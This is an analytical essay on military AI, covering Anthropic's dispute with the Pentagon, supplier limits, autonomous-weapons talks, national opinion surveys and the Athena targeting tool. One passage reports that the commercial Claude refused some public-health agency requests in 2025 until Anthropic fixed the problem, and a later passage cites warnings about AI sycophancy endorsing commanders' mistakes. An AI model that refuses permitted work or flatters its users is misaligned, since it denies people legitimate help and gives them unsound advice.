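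These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company that cannot access a deployed model still trains the next one. But that is true of every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from its competitors by openly refusing a demand. The department can argue that the refusal revealed a motive for sabotage. The counterargument is that a saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet, and that punishing open refusal gives suppliers a reason to hide their objections.

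On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

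### What the suppliers' terms would prevent

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which reportedly provides that OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required. This limit depends on what the law and the department's own policy require. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch, so the clause may add little to existing rules. If the department relaxed the directive, it would presumably relax the limit on OpenAI's models too. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on government policy in this way.

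Anthropic's terms also left many uses unrestricted. An officer could apparently have asked Claude to summarise intelligence about a possible target, and then approved a strike, without breaking either restriction. The company's limit, like the directive, applies to weapons that act without a person, while the testimony about targeting in Gaza concerns strikes that people approved.

### Who should set the limits

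Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different arguments. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a manufacturer's judgment about its product. An aircraft company that knows a wing will fail above a certain speed should say so, even to a customer who knows far more about air combat. This argument should weaken as models become more reliable.

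The restriction on surveillance is more political. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but legislators normally decide what the law should allow, and technical knowledge of Claude gives the company no special authority on how to balance security against privacy.

The main objection to supplier limits is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. Arms manufacturers don't choose an air force's targets, and a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement by the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

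A model can refuse requests, as the commercial version of Claude did in 2025 with some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no evidence that the agency suspected malice or negligence. The military version had no safeguard that could intervene in an operation, so Anthropic's disputed terms let it complain about a breach of contract but not stop an attack.

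The two sides accept more of each other's case than their public quarrel suggests. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The California court held that the department is free to choose its supplier. The two sides still disagree about whether a company can sell to the armed forces on conditions, and how severely the government may treat one that insists on them.

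The case for letting an elected government decide is strong, but it is a better argument for legislation than for "all lawful uses". Where Congress has passed no law, that phrase leaves the choice to the department. A statute would set the same limit for every supplier, and commanders would not have to check each contract. Until there is one, a company's refusal is defensible but gives limited protection, because the department can buy a similar model from a competitor.

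### Nuclear launch

Governments have gone furthest in ruling out delegation for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment is a treaty, and a later government can abandon them.

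The Senate committee's draft would turn part of this policy into American law. It would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023.

An absolute rule is easier to accept for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. A launch based on a false alarm could kill millions of people, and launch decisions are so rare that a machine could not realistically build up a record that showed it was reliable. A ban on autonomous weapons is contentious because of the argument that better machines would save civilians, but that argument therefore has little support in the case of nuclear launch.

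But the proposed ban covers only the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to prohibit the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Software could also still help judge whether an enemy attack is under way. The president would make the final decision, but with only a few minutes to respond to a warning, might have no practical way to check the information behind it. The 2022 commitment was broader because it also covered actions that inform the decision.

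### The talks at the United Nations

American policy has also shaped the international negotiations. States first took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the formal group of government experts. Before the group's session in March 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a new binding agreement, while other states wanted to add specific rules for these weapons to existing humanitarian law.

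At that session the American delegation objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Other delegations considered this too weak. The commander of the drone in the valley can exercise good-faith judgment by studying the area before launch, and then lose all contact with the drone. Human control, by contrast, suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does, or at least that its task is narrow enough for the commander to foresee the result.

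The elements the experts agreed on in September include both "control" and "human judgment", so each side's preferred term is in the text. The experts needed consensus, so a text that favoured only one side could not have passed. More than 70 states reportedly supported moving to negotiations by the end of the March session, but that was not enough to secure a mandate in November.

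## How national and military culture shapes the limits

*Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) lists South Korea's government among twelve that oppose a ban, along with those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and India. Yet in a December 2018 Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...*, 74 percent of South Koreans opposed using such weapons. Only Turks were more opposed. The gap between South Korean opinion and policy is wide, though someone can object to a weapon without wanting a treaty against it. Opinion was closer to policy in India, where 50 percent of respondents favoured using the weapons.

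Even differences in public opinion between countries may have causes other than culture. One country may have a more dangerous neighbour, or more people who use AI at work, or pollsters may have asked its people a different question.

### How far countries differ

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the best recent comparison, an Ipsos survey of the general public in nine countries. Between January and March 2026, 1,000 adults in each country rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses included analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, identifying targets for air strikes, and a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

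The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. Across all six uses, average support was highest in China, at 5.39, and lowest in Britain, at 4.61. The table gives three of the answers from the other eight countries. Its last column shows agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Autonomous system that destroys enemy units | Machines should never decide about life and death |
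|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Support for the satellite image task barely differs between countries, but support for the autonomous system differs by more than a point. Nationality still predicts very little about a person's overall support for military AI, because only about 5 percent of the variation lies between countries. In the survey's estimates, national averages typically differ from the overall mean by about 0.28 points, while individuals typically differ from their own country's average by about 1.25 points.

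The 5 percent includes national differences with other causes, such as threat and law, and leaves out cultures within a country, such as those of a region or a profession, so it is not a measure of culture. Careless answers also add to the variation within countries, so the true national share is probably somewhat higher. A small difference between publics can become a large one between armies, because a government sets one rule for all its soldiers.

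About half of the difference in support between countries disappeared when Jungherr and colleagues accounted for people's other attitudes. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkishness, a readiness to see military force as legitimate. They conclude that countries differ mainly in how many people hold each attitude, and less in how those attitudes affect support. Culture could still play a role, since optimism about technology may be part of a country's culture. But hawkishness alone doesn't explain the differences between countries, since Italians were much less hawkish than Britons (3.72 against 4.94) yet more willing to accept the autonomous system.

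### Explanations that can pass for culture

Question wording matters at least as much as nationality. Spaniards agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but they gave an above-average rating to a system that kills without human intervention. The survey's terms for the system and its targets, "defence system" and "enemy units", may have made respondents think of a gun shooting at invaders. Reversing the scores in the table's last column puts support for machines deciding about life and death at around 2 in every country, two or more points below support for the autonomous system. The largest gap between countries on either question is only 1.17 points. The two questions used different answer labels, so the comparison between them is rough.

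Wording may also explain why Chinese opinion looks so different from one poll to the next. In 2018, 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026, the autonomous system's average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, not in China. Chinese opinion may have changed between the polls, but Ipsos ran both, and in 2018 it asked directly about weapons that campaigners call killer robots. When it asked about such weapons again in December 2020, 62 percent of respondents in 28 countries were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

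Many people may have no settled opinion. About a third of the French respondents in 2026 gave no rating for the autonomous system, compared with a tenth in Taiwan.

Threat is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is mixed. Finland and Taiwan each have a much stronger neighbour they have reason to fear, yet their publics differ widely on the autonomous system. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI, but moving from complete trust to complete distrust predicts a rise of only about 0.3 points. Threat seems to matter more to officers, since the Finnish officers shifted towards wider use of AI in two years, which is fast for a cultural change. Jungherr and colleagues left out Ukraine, where autonomous drones are already part of the fighting, so their results can't show how being under attack affects opinion.

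The most useful evidence on experience with AI comes from an aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn gave to about 9,000 adults in 2022, with results published in 2024. The participants lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The researchers pooled the answers and adjusted for each country's baseline, so the experiment shows how people in general respond to advice, not which nation relies on machines most. Nationality would be hard to isolate anyway, because the Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults, who may know more about AI than a cross-section of Japanese adults does.

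Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, meaning that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know a lot are more careful.

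That explanation goes a little beyond the data. The study counted any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate does not by itself mean more automation bias. The drop at the highest scores is also based on few people, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that reached 0.86, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. But a spread of nine percentage points is large enough to make two countries appear to differ if most people have used AI in one and few have in the other.

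General trust in AI also affected whether evidence persuaded people. Participants with above-average trust relied more on an AI described as extensively tested. The description influenced the others less than their existing opinion did. If officers in two armies start from different levels of trust, the same test report may reassure only one of the groups.

In an earlier survey, Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 41 percent of Americans under 35 supported using them, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 to 64. But in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, older and younger people changed their answers about equally often. A younger army might therefore express more support for AI than an older one without relying on it more.

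Law is the hardest factor to separate from culture, because each shapes the other. An officer who has trained for ten years under a rule requiring human approval may come to see the rule as a moral principle. In Lushenko's experiment, regulation raised American officers' trust, so what looks like a cautious or permissive culture may partly be a response to the rules in force.

Experiments that give people in several countries the same scenario avoid some of these problems. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect, but support was higher overall in China. People in these countries thus seem to start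 from different levels of support but react to the same considerations. Higher support in China could be cultural, or could reflect optimism about AI or caution about criticising the armed forces to a pollster.

Stronger evidence about military culture would come from giving officers of the same rank in several countries identical tasks, and measuring their experience with AI and how threatened they feel. A national difference that remained after accounting for those two factors would be more likely to reflect culture than any difference in these surveys. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) compare Japanese public attitudes with those in France, India and the United States in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, and Bernhard Seidl examines Japan's public debate in a chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The Japanese public's views may differ from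 those of the country's soldiers as much as West Point cadets' views differed from those of civilians.

### Command in China and the United States

Under mission command, a superior states the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020) calls this a pillar of the US Navy's culture for centuries. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has traditionally kept more decisions at the top, and political commissars from the Communist Party share authority with commanders. One might guess that Americans will therefore delegate readily to machines and that Chinese officers won't, or that an army which distrusts its officers will hand their work to software. Either guess is too simple, because both traditions contain arguments for and against delegation:

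| Tradition | Argument for delegating to AI | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Mission command | A machine, like a subordinate, can receive an aim and limits and work out the rest | A machine may not understand what the commander really wants, and cannot answer for the result |
| Central command | Headquarters can direct a battle without depending on officers it doubts | A machine that acts alone is one more subordinate outside headquarters' control |

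Chinese leaders have bluntly criticised their own officers. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, a study based largely on Chinese-language sources, describes a complaint about the "five incapables" dating from 2015. It said that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. These failings could be a case for software that does some of these things for them. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, adds that AI-enabled command could be a way to overcome potential disloyalty.

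CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for decision-support systems, among many other uses of AI. But the PLA also responded to the five incapables with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces, to improve its commanders' judgment. According to Kania, it wants junior commanders to use "subjective initiative", roughly their own judgment in an uncertain situation, within a system that stays centralised at the top.

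Some Chinese strategists want to go further. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, find a tension in Chinese military writing between central political control and the growing demands that future war will place on human decision-makers. Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) reports that mission command already appears in some special forces and in warships far from home. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that commissars' equal rank with commanders may slow decisions that AI would otherwise speed up.

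Official Chinese writing on AI and command insists more on human authority than the stereotype of an authoritarian army would suggest. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles published in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, between 2018 and mid-2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase looks like a steady official line rather than sudden alarm.

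The newspaper's main reason for keeping humans in command is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. This is close to Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons and to what many officers told researchers in Finland. The newspaper's articles justified human command in operational terms over twenty times as often as in terms of party control. Lim warns that this ratio shows how writers argue for human command but not their motives, since defending commanders can also serve a political purpose. Official newspaper articles are evidence of what the institution authorises, but not of what Chinese officers believe. American doctrine on mission command is similarly limited as evidence of what happens in American headquarters.

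Chinese writers also distrust AI for practical reasons. PLA Daily has warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. Another article, reported by the South China Morning Post, called AI sycophancy a severe threat to command decisions, because a model that tends to agree with its user may endorse an obvious mistake. An officer who is afraid to contradict a superior would be a poor check on such a model, and this danger exists in any military where commanders dislike being contradicted.

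Lim adds that purges can make military AI less reliable, a problem the newspaper never discusses. By August 2026, purges had removed five of the six men whom Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Officers who have seen their superiors purged have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. If software learns from their reports, it will repeat the exaggeration to leaders who hoped it would give them more accurate information than their officers did. Lim limits this argument to software that depends on human reports, such as planning tools that use readiness or supply figures. A program that spots ships in satellite images would be much less affected.

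These findings don't establish that the PLA cannot fight a modern war. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes wide disagreement among specialists about whether the PLA's cultural and organisational problems are that serious.

American practice is less decentralised than mission command implies. The general who had to approve every bomb dropped in Afghanistan was American, and software that shows the whole battlefield on one screen makes such supervision easier. That could leave a captain with less freedom than before, even if the army still praises initiative in its manuals. Mission command also depends on subordinates understanding why an order was given and adapting when circumstances change, which is hard for a machine. If the bridge a good lieutenant was told to capture no longer matters, she will understand why her commander wanted it and do something more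 useful, while an autonomous weapon with the same order may attack the bridge anyway.

Researchers could test how much these traditions matter by giving Chinese and American officers the same scenario and varying whether the AI advises headquarters or lets a frontline unit act by itself. If central command shapes what officers delegate, Chinese officers should prefer the AI that advises headquarters by a wider margin than American officers do. The two groups might still be equally willing to delegate overall.

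### Trusting a pilot who shares the danger

Professional culture may explain some disagreements among Americans. Joint terminal attack controllers accompany ground troops and call in air strikes near them, so a small mistake can kill the people they are there to protect. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed these controllers about whether they would choose crewed or uncrewed aircraft, and interviewed them at bases across the United States. According to their article in War on the Rocks, they also recruited through veterans' groups and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions.

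The controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that people on the ground saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft". Some described drone pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" whose distance from the battlefield had cut their emotional connection to the troops. Their related article, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), contrasts this distrust with the Pentagon's plans to invest heavily in uncrewed and increasingly autonomous systems.

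The drones had human pilots, so the controllers were distrusting a distant person rather than refusing to let a machine decide. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI, but good evidence that soldiers want more than accuracy from whoever supports them. If they doubt a human pilot who shares none of their danger, they may doubt software even more, or they may accept it more easily because nobody expects a program to care about them.

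Critics thought the preference came from the aircraft or from inexperience. The American defence think tank CNAS (2018) pointed to the "soda straw" view from a drone's camera, which is sharp but so narrow that the pilot may miss what is happening nearby. Better sensors could fix that. A reply in War on the Rocks objected that the study didn't report how many controllers had ever called in a drone strike, and that drone pilots care intensely about supporting troops. Another reply there cited the battle for Raqqa in Syria, where ground forces kept asking for drones although other aircraft were available.

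The demand at Raqqa is a serious objection because it shows what people asked for in combat, not only what they said in a survey. But it doesn't fully refute the study. Troops may want a drone overhead for hours to watch a street and still prefer a pilot in a cockpit when the enemy is fifty metres away. If experience is the explanation, the controllers who have worked most with drones should trust them most. A survey could check this by recording how many drone strikes each controller had directed.

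Organisational habits add to these differences. CSET showed that the US Army and Navy use similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, under quite different procedures. The Australian cadets' answers about the most independent robot also varied somewhat by service, even though they attended the same academy.

### When allies permit different tasks

Allies can disagree about delegation for any of these reasons and still have to fight together. Fleck counts 127 countries in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons, 12 against and 53 without a clear position. A coalition could easily include states from all three groups.

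Suppose three allies are hunting the rocket launcher from the earlier example. Country A lets a drone search a valley and attack any launcher it finds. Country B requires an officer to approve each target. Country C does too, and also forbids its forces from helping another country's weapons choose targets. C's radar detects the launcher first. If C shares the location over a common network, A's drone may use it to attack, and C will have contributed to a strike that its own rules prohibit. If C withholds the location, the launcher may fire again at B's troops.

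A similar problem arises when A's software only recommends targets and B's officer approves the strikes. B's rules may require the officer to check the evidence, but A may refuse to share it because it would reveal how A's sensors work. An approval would then meet B's requirement that an officer sign off, but the officer would have no real basis for the decision.

Applying the strictest member's rules to the whole coalition would be simple, but the other members might refuse if they thought it would lead to more deaths. The coalition could instead give each member its own area, so that A's drones search one valley and B's officers approve strikes in the next. This arrangement fails when the launcher drives from one valley to the other. Giving each task to a member whose rules allow it is more flexible, but it tempts a coalition commander to send every difficult strike to the ally that scrutinizes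 strikes least.

Whatever the arrangement, allies need to know how a target was produced. Each shared target could carry a record of the sensors that detected it, whether software or a person identified it, who checked it and when, and which members may act on it. C could then let its allies use the launcher's location to warn B's troops but not to guide A's drone. This restriction works only if A's network enforces it and A's commanders respect it under fire. The allies also have to agree beforehand on what terms like "human approved" mean, because that could be an hour's study in one army and a few seconds in another.

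## Athena AI: from ethical questions to system requirements

Athena AI is an Australian targeting tool that labels what appears in camera images and searches for civilians, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols such as the red cross. When it finds one, it warns the operator that the person or object is not a lawful target. It also shows its confidence in each label and an estimate of the blast damage.

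*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Athena team turned ethical concerns into a design. Stephen Bornstein runs the company that makes Athena, and four of the other five authors worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that helped to design it. They know the project well but have reasons to present it favourably. They report that its ethical reputation led to business growth.

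### The method

The case study shares its title with a report on a workshop in Canberra in 2019, Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The workshop brought together 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, universities, arms manufacturers and the International Committee of the Red Cross. On an online platform, 56 of them proposed 84 ethical hypotheses, added evidence for or against them, and voted. The organisers grouped the best-supported ideas, together with points from later consultations, into 20 topics under five "facets":

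| Facet | Question | Some of its topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education, command |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Human factors, confidence, resilience |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Safety, supply chain, testing |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability, accountability |

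A hypothesis passed only if more than 80 percent of voters agreed with it and the evidence for it clearly outweighed the evidence against. This rule is good at finding common ground, but it filters out questions that thoughtful people disagree on, such as whether a machine may ever decide to kill.

The method offers three tools. In a checklist, the project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with human operators, the ethical frameworks and experts the team will use, and how the team will test the system. A risk matrix lists, for each activity, the ethical issue, the risk, the planned actions, a deadline, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. For large projects with high ethical risk, the contractor also writes a programme plan for when to run legal and ethical tests and how to supervise subcontractors. Devitt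 and colleagues published this plan as a draft, and their report does not represent an official position of the Australian defence department.

The sample row in the matrix shows how such tools can become paperwork. The issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is high, the action is to "evaluate bias and conduct de-biasing", and the work is 50 percent complete. The row includes no acceptable level of bias and no method for measuring it. The risk column is for danger to the project's objectives, not to people, and the example of a good outcome is more support from stakeholders.

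Devitt and colleagues defend the tools by noting that developers already have to document technical risks. They argue that similar documents for ethical risks make developers look for problems early and give someone the job of fixing each one. This defence is reasonable, but a product that somebody delayed or changed because of a checklist would be better evidence that the checklist works.

### What the Athena team asked and changed

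The Athena project began in 2018, before the workshop, and supplied some of the method's tools, so its success is not an independent test of the method. From the start, the team made "improved ethical decision making" one of the main measures of the system's performance.

A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which soldiers had to make difficult decisions based on little intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then worked out with the engineers how software could support the law and the rules of engagement, and what this would look like in code. This work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of Athena's performance and changes in the law.

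The team also used a worksheet called the Data Ethics Canvas, which led it to ask what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabeled something. It listed the risks in a matrix and reviewed them at each milestone.

According to Roberson and colleagues, this work led to changes in how the team trained the AI. The team keeps training footage separate from test footage, and can trace every version of the software to its data, settings and test scores. Operators see the system's confidence and learn when to cross-check a label. These choices are sensible, and the case study shows that the team took ethics seriously, but it does not follow any single question through to a change in the product. It also reports no error rates, such as how often Athena overlooks a red cross.

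A company brochure, Athena AI (2023), lists independent reviews by the human-factors group of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and by a research institute at Deakin University. In an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein said that the government scientists had tested Athena with the controllers who call in air strikes, in a scenario where civilians and protected people changed roles. He said the controllers made faster and more lawful decisions with Athena, but he gave no figures. Published results from the scientists themselves would be much stronger evidence.

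### How early design serves the legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. This wording is broader than that of the American directive, which excludes software that is not a weapon, so the article may well cover a tool like Athena.

Roberson and colleagues write that these reviews typically happen late in procurement, which leaves little room to change the design. The Athena team instead prepared for the review during development, with help from the consultancy International Weapons Review. A government lawyer who later examines the system can see which legal rules the designers considered and which tests the software passed. The government still needs to reach its own conclusion, because Athena's brochure names the consultancy as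 a key partner.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, doubt that such a review can be conclusive for AI, because nobody can fully predict how an AI system will behave. They are writing about software that advises leaders on whether to go to war, and it is nearly impossible to establish afterwards whether such advice was right. Athena's task is easier to check, because people can verify whether a vehicle carries a red crescent. The Athena team's records would make it practical for lawyers to approve one fixed version of the software for stated conditions and require new tests whenever the company retrains it.

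### One concern, followed to a signature

In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although the organisation had reported the hospital's location. Devitt and colleagues cite this as a human error that software might help prevent by recognising protected symbols. But the software could also cause a similar error if it mistook an ambulance for a military truck.

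The table turns this concern into a design requirement, a testable statement of what the system must do. The example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What the army writes down |
|---|---|
| Concern | The software labels an ambulance as a military truck, and a soldier has it attacked |
| Limit | The system must not present a marked medical vehicle as a target |
| Maximum miss rate | In daylight and within 1,000 metres, the system fails to warn about at most 1 in 100 marked medical vehicles |
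| Maximum false alarms | It wrongly warns about at most 5 in 100 military vehicles |
| Stated confidence | About 90 percent of the labels it shows at 90 percent confidence are correct |
| Behaviour when unsure | Below 90 percent confidence, it shows "unknown" and asks for another view |
| Test | 299 separate encounters with medical vehicles, using footage the developers have never seen, without a single miss |
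| Remaining risk | A named brigadier from outside the project accepts it in writing, for these conditions and this version only |

Under the requirement, a missing warning counts as a failure because Athena marks what soldiers may not attack. If Athena usually warns about ambulances, an operator may take a missing warning as permission to fire.

The test uses 299 encounters because a system that missed 1 in 100 ambulances would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 299) of getting through them all without a miss. A result with no misses is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1 in 100. But a system that misses only 1 in 200 would still fail this test 78 percent of the time, so a larger test that allows a few misses would be fairer. In either test, 299 frames of the same ambulance would count as one encounter, because a system that misreads one frame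 will probably misread the next.

The limit on false alarms is necessary because a system could otherwise avoid missing any ambulances by putting a warning on every vehicle. Even 5 false alarms per 100 military vehicles may be too many. If a unit sees 1,000 military vehicles and 10 ambulances, it will get up to 50 false warnings and about 10 correct ones, so five out of six warnings could be wrong. Soldiers would soon learn to ignore them. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more ambulances, so somebody has to decide how many extra misses are acceptable.

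Confidence scores can also mislead. Devitt and colleagues warn that the usual score does not show whether the software has learned the right category. The software might label an ambulance converted from a local delivery van a "military truck" with 97 percent confidence because it has never seen a similar vehicle. The test should therefore include unfamiliar vehicles, and the system should label most of them "unknown".

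*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrates how a system could handle uncertainty. In its scenario, software on a submarine cannot classify a boat as civilian or military and prompts the user for help. A coloured overlay shows that a harpoon on deck raised the military score. A person can recognise the harpoon as fishing equipment and correct the mistake, which the label "unknown" alone would not have explained.

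An enemy may also abuse the protection. Fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan have used ambulances as car bombs, and an enemy could paint red crosses on trucks to fool the software. This is a reason for the system to warn soldiers rather than block their weapons. Devitt and colleagues also describe a stricter design, "minimally just AI", which would divert a strike from a red cross or stop a missile from hitting an airliner. This would protect people when a soldier ignores a correct warning, but it would also protect an enemy who fakes the symbol. The case for blocking is strongest for airliners, which an anti-aircraft missile should never hit.

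The brigadier's signature fills a gap in the method's risk matrix, which has a person assigned to carry out each action but nobody to accept the remaining risk. If the army expects to encounter 200 ambulances during a deployment, a miss rate of 1 in 100 means about two will appear without a warning. The brigadier should see that figure before signing and must have the power to refuse.

The army also needs to test soldiers and software together. Labels modelled on Athena's had no significant effect in the experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, although it did not test the real product. A system could meet every technical requirement in the table and still fail to protect ambulances if soldiers fire anyway. The army could also require that soldiers using the tool attack fewer protected vehicles than soldiers without it. The system should also record ignored warnings so that the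 army can determine whether the software, the training or the soldier was at fault.

### Other cases, other gaps

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) applies the method to a future system that lets one person command many uncrewed vehicles. The future system is based on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people.

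Unlike the Athena team, which could address most of the problems it found within its own product, Gaetjens and colleagues mostly found problems that no software company can solve. They recommended that the defence department decide when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions made by or with AI, train them accordingly, and set rules for collecting and using data.

They also had questions for developers about a future system that might track an operator's eyes and voice and show less information when the operator seems overloaded. This could improve concentration, but it might hide a fact that would have stopped an attack, and it's unclear whether the operator should then take the blame. Requiring that the system never hide a warning about a protected person could address part of this problem. Gaetjens and colleagues add that an algorithm closer to how people ought to decide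 may be more helpful than the fastest or most accurate one.

The exercise also exposed faults in the method. Twenty topics were too many to treat equally, and the method gave no way to pick out the most important ones. It didn't define terms such as "ethical risk" or connect the facets to the checklist and the matrix. Devitt co-wrote the method, this study and the Athena case study, so it is to her credit that the criticism is so specific, but the method still needs a trial by people who had no part in creating it.

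The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from a fictional case. An operator is flying an explosive drone towards enemy armoured vehicles while jamming threatens to cut the connection. The drone can finish the attack by itself, but it cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment. She waits until the drone is well past her own troops, confirms a target and switches on autonomous mode. The video cuts out several hundred metres before impact. The drone hits the right vehicle, but she could not have called it off.

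Since nobody can control the drone after it loses signal, the agency wants a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people set the rules and the drone's fallback actions in advance. It also wants operators to learn the system's limits, so that their trust matches its reliability. If the drone kills friendly troops, the armed forces should share responsibility with the operator, who may suffer for the rest of her life.

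The agency asks whether a drone that loses sight of its target will look for the same vehicle again or choose another. An army could turn this question directly into a requirement that the drone never choose another vehicle, and test it by hiding the target behind smoke while a similar vehicle drives past. It is harder to specify who has authority as control passes between operator and drone, and the agency says that regulation has yet to make this clear.

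### What has become of the official toolkits

Much of the gap that Gaetjens and colleagues identified remains in Australia. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, calls the country's policy on military AI the right one but reports criticism that it is "thin on implementation". The targeting doctrine is still under review and does not yet settle what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to act on an AI recommendation from an ally's system.

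Other governments have similar principles. The Pentagon adopted five in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's six, from 2021, largely overlap with these and add lawfulness. As Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB note, a set of principles written for the British government's defence laboratory covered only support work and non-violent operations such as cyber defence. It left combat, which raises the hardest cases, for later papers.

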